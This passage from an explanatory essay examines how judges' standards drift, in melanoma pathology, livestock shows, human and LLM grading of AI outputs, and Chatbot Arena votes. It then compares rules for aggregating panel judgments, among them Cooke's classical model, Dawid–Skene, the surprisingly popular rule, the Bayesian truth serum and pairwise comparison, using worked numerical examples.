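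A board that behaved like this could persuade researchers to propose better studies, yet keep rejecting proposals and conclude that little had improved. The participants were only role-playing, though, and a real board can consult written rules and past decisions.

According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, people usually become more reluctant to report what they are looking for when it is rare, but the effect can depend on feedback. People who learn after each answer whether they were right tend to narrow the category, while people who don't tend to widen it. Judges of essays or research proposals seldom get such feedback, so widening is probably the greater risk for them.

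### Reading old biopsies again

Doctors have been diagnosing more melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, for decades. In the English region of East Anglia, annual diagnoses rose from 9.39 to 13.91 per 100,000 people between 1991 and 2004, and almost all of the increase was in the earliest stage. *Melanoma epidemic* (2009), which reports these figures, favors the explanation that pathologists had begun to call more of the moles they examined melanoma, over the alternatives that the disease had become more common or that doctors were catching it earlier.

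Rereading old slides can show whether pathologists' standards have changed. Tissue on a slide from 1988 cannot become more diseased, so if today's pathologists find more melanoma in it than the original readers did, they must be reading it differently.

In *Increased diagnosis of thin superficial spreading melanomas* (2012), Frangos and colleagues took 40 slides from 1988 to 1990 that pathologists at Massachusetts General Hospital had originally diagnosed as 11 thin melanomas and 29 severely atypical moles, which look abnormal but are not cancer. Nine pathologists reread the slides in 2008 and 2009 and diagnosed an average of 18 melanomas. On each of the 11 slides first diagnosed as melanoma, a majority agreed with that diagnosis, and a majority also diagnosed melanoma on 4 of the 29 mole slides.

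Chance could explain part of the rise. *Histopathologic reassessment of melanoma and other melanocytic skin lesions* (2022) describes a large American study in which the same pathologist sometimes gave a slide a different diagnosis a few months later. Only 11 of the 40 slides in Frangos and colleagues' set were originally diagnosed as melanoma, so random changes would tend to raise the number of melanomas. If the nine pathologists had changed a fifth of the old diagnoses at random, they would have averaged 14.6 melanomas. To average 18 by chance alone, they would have had to change 39% of the diagnoses, and the majority would probably have reversed two or three of the original melanomas. The majority reversed none, so the standard had probably changed.

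The test also differed from ordinary practice. The pathologists had one slide per case, no information about the patient, and only two diagnoses to choose from. A pathologist who would normally have reported an uncertain result may have chosen melanoma to be safe.

Other studies have mixed results. The medical news site the limbic describes one in which pathologists re-examined 1,179 moles from the 1980s and reclassified 10% of them as atypical. But in *Temporal change in diagnostic criteria as a cause of the increase* (1991), van der Esch, Muir and colleagues had pathologists in nine countries review diagnoses from around 1930, 1955 and 1980. They concluded that changed criteria were unlikely to explain the rise in melanoma. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the standard may have changed mainly after 1980.

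Newer readings may also be more accurate. *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma* describes a shift from significant underdiagnosis to overdiagnosis within a few decades, which implies that part of the change corrected earlier mistakes. Those mistakes could be serious. *Years of life lost in patients with a false-negative diagnosis* uses a German registry to study melanomas that doctors first mistook for something harmless.

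Patients' later health usually can't show whether pathologists are right about the moles they now call melanoma. Surgeons had usually removed the mole, which cures most early melanomas, so a patient who stayed healthy could have had either a melanoma or a harmless mole. Working pathologists get similarly lopsided feedback. They may be sued for missing a melanoma, but when they call a harmless mole melanoma, the patient's survival doesn't reveal the mistake.

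According to *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ*, specialists in skin pathology give more severe diagnoses than general pathologists do for the same slides, and specialists who see more of these cases give more severe diagnoses still. Experience may help them recognize early cancer, or it may make them more cautious, so their greater expertise does not establish that the more severe diagnoses are more accurate. Nearly half of the specialists in one survey thought their own field overdiagnosed the earliest form of melanoma.

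### Cattle and dogs in the show ring

At livestock shows, the judges' decisions affect which animals breeders produce next. In the 1930s and 1940s, judges at American cattle shows favored short-legged, compact animals. They had a practical reason at first, because such cattle fattened early and gave smaller cuts of beef. Breeders bought bulls from the winning herds, and the average Hereford became more compact. The next champion had to be even more compact to stand out, and it became the model for breeders and new judges. Many judges were breeders who had succeeded under earlier judges.

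By the late 1940s, dwarf calves were appearing in many herds. They often had bulging foreheads and labored breathing, and many died young. A calf has this kind of dwarfism only if it inherits the gene from both parents, so each calf of two healthy carriers has a one in four chance of being a dwarf. If 10% of breeding cattle are carriers and mate at random, one calf in 400 is a dwarf, and if 40% are carriers, one in 25 is. The gene can therefore spread widely before most breeders notice a problem.

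Geneticists suspected that carriers of the dwarfism gene looked slightly more compact than other cattle. If so, the judges had been favoring carriers without knowing it. In 1956 a survey of Hereford breeders identified about 50,000 animals in 47 states that had produced dwarfs.

Breeders then abandoned many of the affected bloodlines, and judges' preferences reversed. By the 1980s, judges were giving prizes to very tall cattle, which cost more to feed. Champions from 1950 and 1985 would probably have done badly in each other's era, even if the judges in each period agreed closely with one another.

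Rewriting a breed standard does not immediately change what judges think a good bulldog looks like, especially if they learned it from decades of champions. Britain's Kennel Club revised its standards in 2009 to discourage exaggerated features. Katy Evans and Vicki Adams reported in 2010 that British breeders' bulldogs needed a cesarean section for 86% of litters, largely because the puppies' heads are so big. At the club's 2012 Crufts show, vets examined the winners of 15 breeds with known health problems, and six failed, including the bulldog and the Pekingese, though some owners disputed the findings.

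### Criteria that change during grading

People who grade the output of AI models can change their standards within an hour. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine developers grade the answers of a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. The developers needed criteria to grade the answers, but they discovered many of them by grading. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift".

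Some developers added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake. Others reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing many such answers, they required only most of the items to be proper nouns. Twice, one of these two gave a bad grade to an answer that seemed acceptable, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

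A developer who adds a criterion after noticing a new mistake seems to be learning. Relaxing a criterion because the model keeps failing it is more worrying, since the developer might have kept the stricter version if they had started with a better model.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked dietitians, math teachers, people who had used services like theirs, and five language models to write criteria before and after reading three AI responses. Before reading, the professionals drew on their training. One dietitian, for example, wanted the model to recommend only cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. After reading, all the groups wrote criteria about features of the responses. Agreement among these later lists may therefore come from having read the same three responses rather than from a shared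 view of what makes a good answer.

Some developers accept that criteria will change and build tools that allow for this. The scoring tool in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), for example, derives its rules from the outputs themselves. The first answers are still graded on different criteria from the last, so a developer should regrade them once the criteria have settled. It also helps to have experts state their approach before they start, as Jafari and colleagues advise, because this records what they wanted before the model influenced them.

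### Testing a panel with old items

Organizers can measure a change in standards by hiding old items in new batches. The foundation could keep clean copies of essays from earlier years, including several near the pass mark, and add a few to each new batch without telling the teachers. If the teachers consistently give these essays lower marks than before, they have probably become stricter. Marks on new essays alone can't show whether the teachers or the essays have changed, and the ICLR ratings had the same problem with reviewers and papers.

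Chatbot Arena happens to provide a test of whether judges' standards change, because some of its models stayed the same for months while others improved. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million votes cast on pairs of unchanged models between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters, who didn't know which models they were judging, could choose one answer, declare a tie or reject both answers as bad. For the same pair of models, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that people judged often in both years, this share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair.

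The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher on their first vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. But throughout 2024, voters who chose a winner picked the stronger model about as often as before. Their pass mark rose, but their ranking of the models stayed about the same. This kind of change therefore matters less to a foundation that only wants to find the best essay than to one that promises a scholarship for every essay scoring above 14.

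As better models arrived, bad answers presumably became rarer, so voters may have started to call answers bad that they would once have accepted, much as Levari and colleagues' participants started to call purple dots blue when blue dots became rarer. Voters may also have asked harder questions. Chen and colleagues did not have the text of the questions, but they found a similar rise among easy questions.

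Old items can also help correct the scores. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly change in other models' pairs, the average rise in rejections for a given model fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

A smaller test suggests that an organizer might need only one old item to detect a change in standards. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each batch contained six ideas from an AI system and, without the researchers' knowledge, the same human-written idea. Between rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned the system to the researchers' first ratings. In the second round, the AI's ideas scored 0.29 points higher out of 10, but the unchanged idea scored 0.44 points higher. When the team subtracted each researcher's change on the unchanged idea, the AI's improvement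 disappeared.

The 0.44-point rise could have been chance, and the corrected change in the AI's scores could plausibly have been anywhere from a fall of 0.77 to a rise of 0.45, so the system may still have improved. Because the ratings vary so much, an organizer would need about 200 repeated ratings for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.44. That means about 40 old essays for each teacher on a panel of five, which the foundation would have to spread over several years.

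Rescoring old work to check whether standards have changed is easier with LLM judges, which don't remember an essay they scored last year unless someone gives them a record of it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a method in which an LLM judge regularly rescores a fixed set of items that people have already labeled. Changes in the product under review can't affect these scores, so if the scores shift, the judge has changed. When Li replaced the judge with a newer model, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. A common alternative, repeating a significance test after every new score, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Even if a test has a small chance of error, repeating it often enough will probably produce a false alarm eventually.

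### Telling drift from learning

A panel that gives old essays different marks when it marks them again may have learned something. If the foundation knows how the writers did at university, it can compare their results with both sets of marks. If the new marks follow the results more closely, the panel has probably learned, provided the teachers didn't know the results when they marked.

Without such a criterion, the foundation can put the same old essays into two piles, one of mostly strong work and one of mostly weak work, and randomly assign teachers to the piles. If the old essays get lower marks in the strong pile, the teachers' standard depends partly on what else they have been reading. A run of stronger entries could then lower the marks of old essays even if the teachers had learned nothing about writing.

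Teachers' reasons can also help explain why an old essay now gets a different mark. A teacher who marks it down because its main statistic is false has found a fault that was always there. One who marks it down because everyone now makes the same argument may be right about the essay today, but the argument may have been original when the pupil wrote it. The correct mark for the same essay can therefore change over time when it depends on qualities tied to the date, such as originality.

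The same is true of usefulness. Chen and colleagues point out that if people really need more from AI than they did in 2023, a satisfaction score should reflect that. They recommend reporting both a current score and one adjusted to a fixed standard. The foundation would need the adjusted marks to tell whether pupils' writing had improved over ten years, but could choose this year's winner by its teachers' current standard.

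## Combining judgments by other rules than majority

A majority vote gives every judge the same weight and uses only their answers. The weights Nitzan and Paroush derived would do better, but they depend on each judge's competence, which organizers rarely know. Organizers can try to estimate it from test questions or from the votes themselves. They can also ask judges for more than a vote, such as a prediction of how their colleagues will answer.

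### Weighting experts by their record

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed his "classical model" for risks that are hard to measure, such as nuclear accidents and melting ice sheets. Experts answer the questions the organizer cares about, along with ten or so seed questions from the same field. The organizer knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. One seed question asked how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016.

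Experts give three numbers for each question: a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If an expert judges her own uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers will be below her low value, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above her high value. Suppose there are *N* seed questions, and *n*ₖ of the true answers fall in a band that should contain a share *p*ₖ. The model calculates

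T = 2 × Σ nₖ ln(nₖ / (N × pₖ))

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance, according to a standard chi-squared distribution. Here are two imaginary experts with ten seed questions each.

| | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
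| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Expert B was overconfident, since six of the ten answers fell outside ranges that should have contained about nine.

The model also scores informativeness, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by her informativeness score. Even if B is twice as informative as A, A gets about 190 times as much weight as B. The organizer can give no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff. The panel's forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

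Organizers rarely learn the answers to the questions they care about, so researchers test performance weighting by holding back some seed questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, later extended the count to 42 of 49 studies.

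These comparisons score forecasts by the same product of calibration and informativeness that sets the weights. On the held-back questions, the weighted forecasts were less well calibrated, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights, but they scored higher overall because their ranges were much narrower. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so the loss in calibration is modest, but someone who mainly wants to avoid outcomes outside the forecast range might prefer equal weights.

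Performance weighting improves single best guesses less than the headline figures suggest. Cooke and colleagues found that a plain average of experts' middle values typically missed the truth by 1.65 times as much as the performance-weighted forecast and 1.46 times as much as the equally weighted one. The equally weighted forecast therefore missed by only about 13% more than the performance-weighted one. Most of the improvement over the plain average came from asking experts for ranges and combining their whole distributions. On the ground beef question, the 48 experts' middle values averaged 533, while the true number was 200. The middle of the combined distribution was close to 200 with either kind of weight, because a few very high guesses barely move it.

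### Objections to performance weights

Robert Clemen tested the method by leaving out one seed question at a time, and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, they have equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If a tester leaves out one of the tails, the remaining flips favor the first expert by four to one. The combined forecast then gives tails only a 32% chance, and the tester scores it on the omitted tail.

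The bias in that example is real, but it depends on the flips being evenly split. After eight heads and two tails, the same test would make weighting look much better than equal weights, even if the coin were fair. The example shows that a few seed questions can change the weights a lot, which is also a problem for anyone using the method.

In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Bolger and Rowe (2015) make the more basic objection that expertise is too hard to measure for unequal weights to bring much benefit. Cooke and colleagues tested whether experts' scores were just luck by shuffling answers at random among the members of each panel. The shuffled panels almost never showed differences between experts as large as those in the real panels. So experts do differ, but this doesn't show that ten questions are enough to rank them. Colson and Cooke describe a study in San Diego where the weighted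 forecast did worse on held-back questions, no matter how many questions were used to set the weights.

Much of the evidence for the method comes from its inventor, but Hemming, Hanea and colleagues also tested it in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*. They used forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef that 58 experts had made in eight groups, and concluded that performance weights can improve a forecast but that nobody can guarantee the improvement in advance.

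An expert's errors on different seed questions can also have a common cause, just as different judges' errors can. Suppose an organizer asks tourism experts to predict visitor numbers in ten countries, and a pandemic then closes all the borders. Every expert will miss all ten questions because of a single mistake, failing to foresee the pandemic. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three social science studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations with related questions, a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%.

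The method fails most seriously when the seed questions don't expose the errors that matter. If our nine teachers practiced on typed essays and then marked handwritten ones, their record wouldn't show their bias towards neat handwriting.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) tests a simpler version on language models, weighting each model by the probabilities it gave to the correct answers on a fifth of the questions in each subject. With seven models of mixed ability, the weighted panel answered 94.3% of the remaining questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 92.3% for a majority vote and 93.5% for the best single model. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the weighted panel scored 87.8%, the majority vote 84.2% and the best model 88.0%. A developer with enough known answers to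 set weights can also use them to find the best model, and using that model alone may be enough. With three leading models of similar ability, weighting made little difference.

### Estimating reliability from the votes

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each judge's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They had in mind medical records, where several doctors may record different things about the same patient. The method needs many items and several judges for each. It estimates an error matrix for each judge, which lists how often she gives each possible answer for each true answer. A doctor might, for example, recognize 95% of bacterial infections but also call 30% of viral ones bacterial.

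The method repeatedly uses its current estimates of the judges' error rates to estimate how likely each answer is to be right, then uses those probabilities to update the error rates. Suppose three doctors classify 100 infections as bacterial or viral. To simplify the arithmetic, assume both kinds are equally common and each doctor is equally accurate on both.

| Votes | Cases |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 70 |
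| Doctor A disagrees with B and C | 5 |
| Doctor B disagrees with A and C | 5 |
| Doctor C disagrees with A and B | 20 |

Treating the majority as correct gives a first estimate of the judges' accuracy. A and B are right 95% of the time, or odds of 19 to 1, and C is right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. When C disagrees with the other two, the odds that A and B are right are 19 × 19 / 4, or about 90 to 1, a probability of 98.9%. When A or B disagrees, the odds that the majority is right are 19 × 4 / 19, or 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A unanimous answer is right with a probability of 99.9%.

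The next step adds up these probabilities for each doctor. Doctor C can expect to be right on 69.95 of the unanimous cases, 4 of the cases where A disagrees, 4 where B disagrees, and 0.2 of the 20 where C disagrees. This puts C's estimated accuracy at 78.2%, down from 80%. The estimates for A and B fall slightly to 94.7%. More rounds barely change the figures, which settle at 94.7% for A and B and 78.0% for C.

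Now suppose A and B trained at the same hospital, where they learned to misread the same symptom, and C was right in all 20 cases where they outvoted her. Suppose also that the unanimous answers were correct and that A and B were wrong whenever they stood alone. Then A and B were each right 75% of the time, and C was right every time. The method still rates C the worst of the three because the votes are the same as before. It assumes that doctors make mistakes independently, and under that assumption A and B would agree so often only if both were usually right.

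The votes would fit equally well if every answer were reversed and A and B were right 5.3% of the time and C 22%. To rule this out, the analyst has to assume that the judges are mostly right. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, build this into their software as a weak starting assumption that each judge is right about 60% of the time.

Data from questions with known answers suggest that the assumption matters in practice. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) studied 40 panels, comparing how well calibrated experts were with how often they agreed about whether the truth lay within their ranges. Experts who agreed more with their colleagues tended to be better calibrated in panels that were well calibrated overall, but worse calibrated in panels that were not.

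Kohli's nine language models share many errors, and combining their judgments with the Dawid–Skene method got 70.7% of the MNLI items right, slightly below the 72.0% from a majority vote. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proposes modeling which judges err together, and proves that voting rules that ignore this dependence can lose accuracy. With only three judges, however, it is impossible to tell from the votes whether two of them agree because both are good or because they make the same mistakes.

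### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule that can select an answer held by a minority. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The rule selects the answer that gets more votes than the group predicted on average.

Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60 of 100 people say yes and predict that 80% of the group will agree. The other 40 say no but know the mistake is common, so they predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction is 76% for yes and 24% for no. "No" gets 40% of the votes, well above its predicted share, so the rule correctly picks it.

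To see why this can work, suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it weren't. People who know these two figures but aren't sure about Philadelphia will predict a share between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual share is 60%, which is lower than they predicted.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the rule on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions judged by dermatologists, and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. If the majority was wrong on 30 questions out of 100, the rule would be wrong on about 24.

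The rule fails if the people who know the answer don't realize that others are mistaken. Suppose the 40 people who know about Harrisburg think it is common knowledge and predict that only 10% will say yes, while the other 60 predict 90%. The average prediction for "yes" is then 58%, but 60% actually say yes, so "yes" is surprisingly popular.

Another problem is that one judge can overrule the rest of a small panel. If nine teachers vote to shortlist an essay and expect everyone to agree, while a tenth votes against it and expects to be alone, the average prediction is 99% in favor. The actual share is lower, at 90%, so the rule rejects the essay. That is the right result if the tenth teacher is the only one who ignores handwriting, but the rule would also reject the essay if she voted against it because she had skipped a page.

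The rule did not reliably help the language models that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested. Choosing the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time on questions from Humanity's Last Exam but no better than chance on the other sets of questions, so reversing the rule isn't reliable either. The researchers suggest that groups of models rarely contain a minority that knows the answer and expects to be outvoted.

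### Paying for honesty

Prelec had used the same two questions in 2004 to design a payment rule, the Bayesian truth serum. It addresses the problem of the wine judges whose organizers paid them to agree, and who did best by calling every wine sound. For each answer, a judge earns

ln(actual share of judges giving that answer / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. She also earns a bonus for predicting the shares accurately.

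Suppose, as before, that half of all wines are faulty, and judges notice a fault in 50% of faulty wines and imagine one in 10% of sound wines. In a large panel of honest judges, those who notice a fault will predict that 43% of the panel reports one, and those who don't will predict 24%. If the wine is faulty, 50% report a fault, while the predictions average 32%. Reporting a fault therefore earns ln(0.50 / 0.32), or about 0.43 points.

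A judge who notices a fault may be mistaken, but she expects to gain 0.20 points by reporting it and to lose 0.19 by hiding it. A judge who notices nothing expects to gain 0.03 by saying so and to lose 0.45 by inventing a fault. Both therefore expect to score higher by reporting honestly, even though the organizers never find out which wines were faulty.

In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried the truth serum in a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. They told some of the psychologists that honest answers would increase a donation to charity. Of those, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. Few people would falsely confess to fraud, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth. But most of the psychologists presumably took the researchers' word that honesty would increase the donation, so the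 survey mainly tested the effect of being told this.

The payments encourage honesty only if judges have similar beliefs about how common each answer is and expect their colleagues to be honest. They also can't make an honest judge accurate. Under this rule, the nine teachers could earn the most by honestly reporting impressions that neat handwriting had influenced.

### Choosing between pairs

Comparative judgment makes each decision simpler by asking which of two items is better. The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the idea in 1927, and exam boards have used it for essays. Many organizers fit the choices to the Bradley–Terry model, in which an essay with score *a* beats one with score *b* with probability

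1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose judges prefer essay X to Y in three out of four comparisons, and Y to Z in three out of four. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a score difference of ln 3, or 1.10, so if Z scores 0, Y scores 1.10 and X scores 2.20. The model predicts that X would beat Z 90% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

A strict teacher and a lenient one can make the same choice between two essays, so comparing pairs removes differences in strictness. It also removes differences in how widely judges spread their marks, which gave some of the wine judges in Paris extra influence. But like ranks, these choices don't record how strong each preference is.

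The method also takes many comparisons. In a 2019 analysis of 49 assessments, San Verhavert and colleagues found that each item needed 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Each comparison involves two essays, so the foundation's sixty essays would need 300 to 420 comparisons to reach 0.70. Some systems save effort by pairing essays that seem close in quality, but Tom Bramley showed in 2015 that this can produce a high reliability figure even when the choices are random.

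Comparisons don't remove a shared bias, so the nine teachers would still choose essays with neat handwriting too often. The fitted scale can also hide a disagreement about standards. If one teacher values originality, another argument and a third prose, as in Condorcet's cycle, each of the three essays wins half of its comparisons and they all get the same score. A reader might then conclude that the essays are equally good.

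The scale has no fixed zero either. If every essay improved by the same amount next year, the choices would look the same. The foundation would have to include old essays in the pairs to find out whether the writing had improved.

### What each method needs from outside the panel

| Method | What the organizer collects | Known answers | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical model | Ranges for seed questions and real questions | Required | Errors that the seed questions don't bring out |
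| Dawid–Skene | Several judges' votes on many items | None | Errors that judges share |
| Surprisingly popular rule | Votes and predictions of others' votes | None | Errors that no informed minority expects |
| Bayesian truth serum | Answers and predictions, with payment | None | Honest mistakes |
| Comparative judgment | Choices between pairs | None | Errors that judges share |

Of the five rules, only the classical model requires a fact that the judges didn't supply, so only it can directly show that most of a panel is wrong. The surprisingly popular rule can also overrule a majority, but it relies on some judges knowing the right answer and knowing that they are outnumbered. An organizer can't check either condition from the votes and predictions alone.

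A few known answers can make the other methods safer. In the example of the three doctors, the Dawid–Skene method gave A and B a 98.9% chance of being right whenever C disagreed with both. Laboratory tests on just five of those 20 patients would expose the mistake, because all five results would match C's classifications. Asking the same doctors to classify a thousand more patients would only increase the method's confidence in A and B.
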